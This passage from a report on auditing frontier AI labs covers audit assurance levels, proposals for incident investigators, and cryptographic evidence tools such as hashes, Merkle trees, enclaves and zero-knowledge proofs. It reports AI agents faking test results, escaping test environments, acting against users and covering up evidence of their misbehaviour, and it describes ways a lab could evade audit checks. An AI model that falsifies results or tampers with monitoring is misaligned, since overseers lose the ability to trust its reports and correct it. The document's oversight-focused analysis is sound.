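Congress had already responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Under the rules that followed, auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years.

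The SEC's rule also covers emails and memos that contain conclusions, analyses or financial data from the audit. On significant matters, the auditor must keep those that contradict its final conclusion as well as those that support it. No AI lab has a comparable general duty in the United States.

An audit team's working papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. They must also show who did and reviewed the work, and when. The team cannot fill a gap with an oral explanation alone. After issuing its report, the firm must assemble the final file within 14 days, a limit that a 2024 rule cut from 45. After that, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason.

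The accounting firm owns the papers, so the client cannot take them back or edit them. The firm must keep the client's information confidential, but the PCAOB can demand it. An embedded assessor who has to leave the transcripts at the lab could not meet the auditors' standard without the lab's help, because a later reader would have only the assessor's notes.

PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose which audits to examine, read the working papers and question the audit team. They found that the auditor had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, and the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. Their reports name the accounting firm but not the client, and federal law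 shields the material they collect from private lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

Firms have tried to cheat these inspections too. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were going to examine. KPMG employees then revised the working papers for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Requiring firms to lock the file works only if someone can detect changes to it.

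Working papers can't make up for evidence the auditor never obtained. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that was supposed to hold the money. Evaluators who read only the transcripts a lab selects run a similar risk.

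### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for bringing this kind of audit to AI. Private auditors would use confidential information to check the labs' claims, while the government would set standards and a body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several other contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work and influence from such a system.

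Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access than ordinary customers. Their contracts were usually confidential, and system cards sometimes omitted the evaluators' names. Most assessments covered a model at a single point in time and included little about how the company made decisions. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test the new version. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 have filled some of these gaps, but the labs still take part voluntarily.

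A sound assessment of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. A lab may have dozens of versions in use, including research models that customers never see. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 might have been accurate and still missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. "Frontier AI Auditing" therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

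It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each higher level gives the auditor more evidence and requires less trust in the lab.

| Level | Duration | Evidence the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with chains of thought; some internal information; written statements from the lab | Differences between policy and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
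| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; detailed logs and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
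| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; surprise inspections of buildings and hardware; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the lab says on trust. An auditor could run private hacking tests for three weeks and report no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel attacks, but could not tell whether the lab had a more capable model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first assessments at this level.

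At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the lab's own tests and compares written policies with what staff actually did. This should catch a lab that reports only its favourable results, at least in the areas the auditor samples. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers are using. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year.

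METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI both have several features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and access to internal data. But each covers a limited subject, so neither is an AAL-2 audit of the whole company.

AAL-3 would let the auditor follow evidence wherever it led, beyond limits such as the dates and questions that OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-funded company or government is actively trying to cheat, such as when checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if substantial investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

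For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to detect withheld evidence. Auditors could account for all of a lab's computing power. If a lab's chips could have done 100 units of work and its disclosed training, testing and customer use add up to 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20. The gap may be due to idle or broken chips, or to an undisclosed model. Auditors could also check randomly chosen logs, compare confidential documents with public ones, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

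If a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the lab. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and a listed company needs a clean opinion to satisfy the SEC. An AI lab can release a model without an auditor's opinion, so it risks only some embarrassment by refusing access, unless customers, insurers or the law start to require an opinion.

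The paper lets each access agreement set the rules for how auditors may store and use what they see. Sarbanes-Oxley instead gave every financial auditor the same record-keeping duty, because Andersen's own policy had proved so easy to abuse.

### Calls for an AI crash investigator

Routine audits would not replace an investigation after something has gone wrong. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian in September 2026 for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

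The proposal includes limits meant to reassure the labs. An investigation would open only after a defined trigger and cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a lab did not face several inquiries at once.

Voluntary disclosure had also failed to give members of Congress all the evidence they wanted. In a letter posted by Rep. Casar's office, House members complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs and called for a full congressional investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September. In a letter to Sam Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report.

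Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, did appear. His written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covered the attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

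In July, METR also proposed that labs track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. With that many cases, a permanent investigator would probably have plenty to do, though many of the cases may be too minor to need one.

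Hawley himself put more emphasis on liability. He was planning a bill to make companies pay for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That would give labs a reason to prevent attacks, but it could also make them less willing to share evidence afterwards. Aviation reduces this conflict by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages while letting courts use its factual findings. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls for the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation, an approach closer to the NTSB's.

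In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Its ability to demand evidence will matter. The Biden administration set up an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, which published a scathing report on Microsoft's security in 2024 but had no subpoena power and no permanent legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

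Congress has not agreed that it needs a new body. At a House hearing on 2 December, some members suggested that existing laws might be enough, as the journalist Lexie White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Existing laws can punish a company, but a lawsuit is designed to settle claims between the parties, while a crash investigator has to publish what it learns even if nobody sues.

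An AI investigator would also have trouble finding out that an incident had happened, which is rarely a problem for the NTSB because a crashed airliner is hard to miss. Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it, and even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. The agency would need strict rules requiring incidents to be reported to it, and the evidence would have to be preserved until the report arrived.

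Airlines don't let the crew decide which measurements the flight recorder stores, and AI labs have at least as much reason to keep their agents away from the logs. In October, METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect the tools that record their behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems. Its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

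### Cost, secrecy and who pays

For the largest labs, cost is the weakest of the common objections. An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost about as much as the free model use OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. The NTSB costs taxpayers roughly $140 million a year and covers railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. But a smaller developer would find $1 million much harder to justify, and Brundage and colleagues describe their figures as very uncertain. They want the amount of scrutiny to depend on the risk, which seems fair as long as someone other than the lab assesses that risk.

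Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because model weights are valuable to thieves and an auditor may also work for a lab's competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, dividing sensitive information among team members, and penalising anyone who leaks it. Accountants and crash investigators already handle trade secrets under comparable rules. The NTSB can publish a trade secret if public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment.

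Having auditors work on-site protects a lab's secrets but is less effective at preserving evidence. The lab could reduce the risk of losing evidence by sealing a copy of everything the auditor read and keeping it for seven years, with a regulator able to open it. The auditor would not own this copy, whereas an accounting firm owns its audit records, but the lab could no longer delete the record or quietly replace it.

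Few people can do this work, and governments struggle to recruit them. This is one reason "Frontier AI Auditing" favours private auditors, with specialist subcontractors and accreditation. A bill proposed in the House in July would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors to examine the security of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors but cannot quickly increase the number of good ones. A public investigator could borrow experts from the labs, as the NTSB borrows them from Boeing, if it kept control of the files and the report. An expert from a competing lab might be especially good at spotting a weak explanation, though the lab under investigation would have reason to worry about exposing its secrets.

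Payment is harder to fix. Enron's fees gave Andersen a strong reason to avoid upsetting its client. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the consulting work that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audits. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have several sources of income and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upward, they want someone other than the lab to pay.

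The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its budget from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so a company cannot cut its funding after a critical inspection. A similar levy on frontier labs could pay for auditors assigned by a public body, but the auditors would still need the labs' permission for access.

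## Checking evidence without handing it over

A lab can use methods from cryptography and chip design to prove certain things about a file without showing it to anyone. This can leave an auditor, court or regulator with less to read and less to take on trust about the rest, but they still have to work out for themselves what a transcript means.

### Sealing a file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as those in the SHA-3 family, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

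A lab can publish the hash of a report today and the report itself next year, a technique cryptographers call a commitment. Anyone can then hash the report and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the lab already had exactly that text when it published the hash.

Anthropic made commitments of this kind in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and more than 99% of the flaws it found were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded that leaving out the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of bug reports and working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with the original document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's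 maintainers.

A footnote says the files "could be empty". In April, readers could not use the hashes to confirm anything about the flaws. The hashes only made possible a later test that Anthropic could fail.

The company now does this on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger that listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November, one for each finding. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and the name of the project when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

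The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a certain day, someone else needs to have saved a copy of the page.

A lab could do the same with evaluation results, but it would need to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contains only "12 of 100 tasks passed", anyone can hash all 101 possible versions of that sentence and see which one matches.

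A lab could also publish hashes of two reports with opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe, then release whichever report suits it. Outsiders therefore have to count the hashes and ask about any reports that remain unreleased. If Chatbot Arena's organisers had published a hash for each of Meta's 27 private scores, readers would at least have seen that 26 were never disclosed.

### Sealing a whole log

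Publishing a separate hash for every transcript would be clumsy, and a lab can seal a whole log with just one. The simplest way is a hash chain, in which the logging software hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

If someone alters record 300, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Publishing the latest hash therefore makes any subsequent change to the records up to that point detectable. But checking record 300 in a chain of 1,024 means working through the 724 records that follow it.

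A Merkle tree avoids this. The lab hashes each of its 1,024 transcripts, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, which the lab publishes.

To prove that transcript 300 is in the set, the lab shows an inspector the transcript and the ten hashes that were paired with its branch, one from each round. The inspector recalculates the ten steps and checks that the result matches the published root. Ten hashes of the usual size take up 320 bytes, and the inspector learns nothing about the other 1,023 transcripts except that they exist. Doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 would need 29 hashes.

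Using a Merkle tree takes very little computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applied one to the internal values a language model calculates while producing an answer. Committing to all of them took 5.8 milliseconds, and preparing the proof for one value took 0.007 milliseconds on average.

A Merkle tree proves only that a transcript is in the set. A lab could leave 50 embarrassing runs out of the tree and still get a valid root.

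### Drawing records at random

Once a lab has committed to a set of transcripts, an inspector can learn a good deal from reading a few of them. Suppose a fraction f of the records is bad, for example because someone altered them before the lab sealed the set. The chance that one random record is good is 1 − f, and the chance that k of them are all good is about (1 − f)^k. The inspector therefore has this chance of drawing at least one bad record:

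1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are bad and the inspector draws 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is about 95%. This calculation assumes the inspector could draw the same record twice, which would not happen in practice, but the difference is small if the set is much larger than the sample. In a set of 1,024 transcripts with ten bad ones, the exact chance for 300 draws is 97%.

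The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every bad record they read, which is a strong assumption. The falsified results in the Hugging Face transcripts were crude tests, and a subtle one might have looked like any other output. If the inspector spots only half of the bad records they read, f effectively halves and the sample has to be about twice as large.

| Share of records that are bad | Draws for a 95% chance, if the inspector recognises every bad record | Draws if they recognise half |
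|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The size of the whole set hardly affects how informative a random sample is, so 300 transcripts reveal about as much about a set of a million as about a set of 100,000. Random inspection is therefore a good way to discourage widespread tampering, but it is impractical for finding rare incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious cases. An inspector choosing transcripts at random would have had to read more than half of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those cases.

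The lab must also commit before anyone chooses the sample, and must not control the choice. Suppose the lab's software computes the sample from the Merkle root. The lab could change one meaningless character in a file to get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this until the sample misses every bad record. If 1% of the records are bad and the sample has 300 draws, about one sample in 20 misses them all, so this would take around 20 attempts, or a few seconds of computing. Cryptographers call this grinding. The inspector can prevent it by choosing the random numbers that select the sample after the lab publishes the root.

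*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses the same order to check that a model ran correctly. The company running the model commits to the computation first, then has to prove only a sample of the model's layers. The researchers tested this on models ranging from GPT-2 to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, though they ran the largest only once.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

Random inspection still requires the lab to show someone some transcripts. A secure enclave can let an evaluator test a model without the lab seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that never leaves the chip.

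Before sending anything in, both sides need to know what the enclave will do with it. They find out through attestation:

1. As each layer of software loads, the machine records its hash.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. The evaluator and the lab compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. If they match, each sends in its material in encrypted form.

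The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the software is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can compute the expected hashes.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a deliberately tiny test. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the code.

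Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their Amazon enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models, so they had to compress the model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The prices listed later in the paper imply that the enclave roughly doubled this, to about 48 times.

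In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave that runs the test signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, then publishes it in a public log. If the lab later serves the model from an enclave too, a customer can check that it is the same model that earned the score. Customers had no such check for OpenAI's o3, whose released version differed from the one behind the company's FrontierMath result.

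In 2026, outside evaluators tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses.

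That arrangement reverses the usual custody of evidence, because the evaluator can take the transcripts away and the lab cannot read them. A lab's promise of zero data retention is also meant to protect the evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has to trust the lab to honor it.

An evaluator using an enclave still has to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to break its protection. In this trial the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this and other weaknesses. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because rebuilding it from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this when it chose to go ahead with the trial.

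The trial therefore protected well against accidents, such as test questions leaking into Google's training data, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Renting the enclave from one of Google's competitors would help, though Google might not want to put its weights there. The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. The Gemini trial used a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% for that type of chip. They expect the largest models to need clusters of enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight GPUs in an enclave and recorded its internal activity,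 which outside evaluators rarely get to see. The enclave made the model about a third slower during recording, mainly because the recording tool forced it to run inefficiently, and about 7% slower in normal use. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, and the model's weights were already public.

The software inside an enclave can also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe, in WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after hashing its software. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to load malicious code, and the attestation would have looked normal.

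NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Any standard should cover what happens to the records. OpenMined's procedure ends by shutting the enclave down and erasing its remaining contents. That protects both sides' secrets, but if the only output is a score, it also destroys the test transcripts. To keep them, the evaluator and the lab need to agree in advance that the enclave will release an encrypted copy.

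### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a trusted chip. It works because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it.

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a lab claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation takes about a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

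Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the model's entire computation. The lab publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that those weights turn a particular prompt into a particular answer. The lab makes the proof zero-knowledge by adding random numbers that hide the weights from the checker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to the test scores of small models. It bundled a proof for each test question with the hash of the model's weights, so a reader could confirm the model's accuracy without having the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor confirm a claimed evaluation figure for a language model without learning anything more about its weights. The test text is public, so the method suits an ordinary benchmark better than a secret set of weapons questions.

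Newer systems can handle larger models, as the table shows. The figures for zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and the others come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
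| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving a two-million-token agent transcript would cost at least $31 and take one GPU more than 12 hours. A lab could afford this for a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts but not for hundreds of millions.

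The proof also covers a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that can vary from run to run, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one standard text, that version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Because Sable doesn't hide the weights, its proofs would gradually leak a secret model's weights, and the leak would be complete enough to matter after about 20,000 proofs.

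FlashProve does hide them, but by default each proof checks only one token, the one that follows a stretch of text. Solberg notes that it would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Solberg is the developer of a rival system, but the criticism is specific enough to check. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can also be used for only 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is aimed at commercial AI services, describes a way to remove this kind of limit.

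A valid proof can still mislead. As the title of *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) suggests, a company could commit to weights that have the shape of a large model but need hardly any computation. The proof would correctly show that the committed weights produced the answer, but not that they belonged to the advertised model.

Agents add another gap because the proof does not check whether the model's inputs are accurate, and those inputs include the results of commands the agent runs. If the agent has tampered with a command so that it prints a false result, the lab can still produce a valid proof of what the model did with that result.

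### An independent log and a second copy

Commitments have the same weakness, because a hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the lab sealed it, but not that the record was true or complete. The most important questions are therefore how the record was made and who could have interfered with it before it was sealed.

The safest place to record an agent's actions is somewhere the agent can't access. The server that runs the model can log every prompt and reply, and a gateway on the network can log every connection the agent's machine makes. If a command's output in the transcript doesn't match the gateway's log, an investigator knows to examine that command. Neither log would expose a false result that never left the agent's machine, so the software that hosts the machine should also record which commands really ran.

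The people whose work is under test shouldn't control these logs either. A team that wants its model released has a reason to discard an unfavourable run, or to restart it and keep only the second attempt. The lab's security staff could run the logger instead, using passwords the evaluation team doesn't have. An outside organisation would be more independent, but it would need a permanent connection to some of the lab's most sensitive systems.

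Proving that no transcripts are missing is harder than proving that none were altered. The logger can partly solve this by giving each run a number and committing to it when the run starts, before anyone knows the result. If run 5,012 has no transcript, the lab has to explain why. A lab that deletes transcripts after 30 days could also keep their hashes. If it then claimed to have found no incidents, readers could see how many transcripts it had already deleted. Neither measure would catch a run on a machine the logger didn't cover, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for a lab's computing power as well.

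A lab could send the root of its log to an outsider every hour. A year of these roots takes up only about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the log's contents. With them, the outsider could show that the lab had later changed a transcript, but couldn't recover one the lab had deleted.

In an arrangement known as escrow, a custodian outside the lab holds a second full copy of the evidence. The lab encrypts each transcript before sending it, so the custodian can store it but not read it. If the lab kept the only key, it could still make the copy useless by refusing to hand the key over. A technique called secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key among several parties.

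The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line, and any number of lines can pass through a single point. Suppose the key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis. The lab, an evaluator and a regulator each get one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. The evaluator and the regulator could then open the transcripts after an incident even if the lab objected, and a thief who broke into only one of the three couldn't read them.

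Escrow has drawbacks. Two keyholders could open files they had no good reason to read, so the agreement has to set out when they may open them and who settles disputes. A second copy also gives thieves another target, as METR's near miss with its transcript viewer suggests, although they would get only encrypted files as long as the keys were safe. Some evaluation transcripts also contain real users' conversations, which nobody should keep forever. The keyholders could destroy their pieces of the key on an agreed date, which would make every copy of the encrypted files unreadable.
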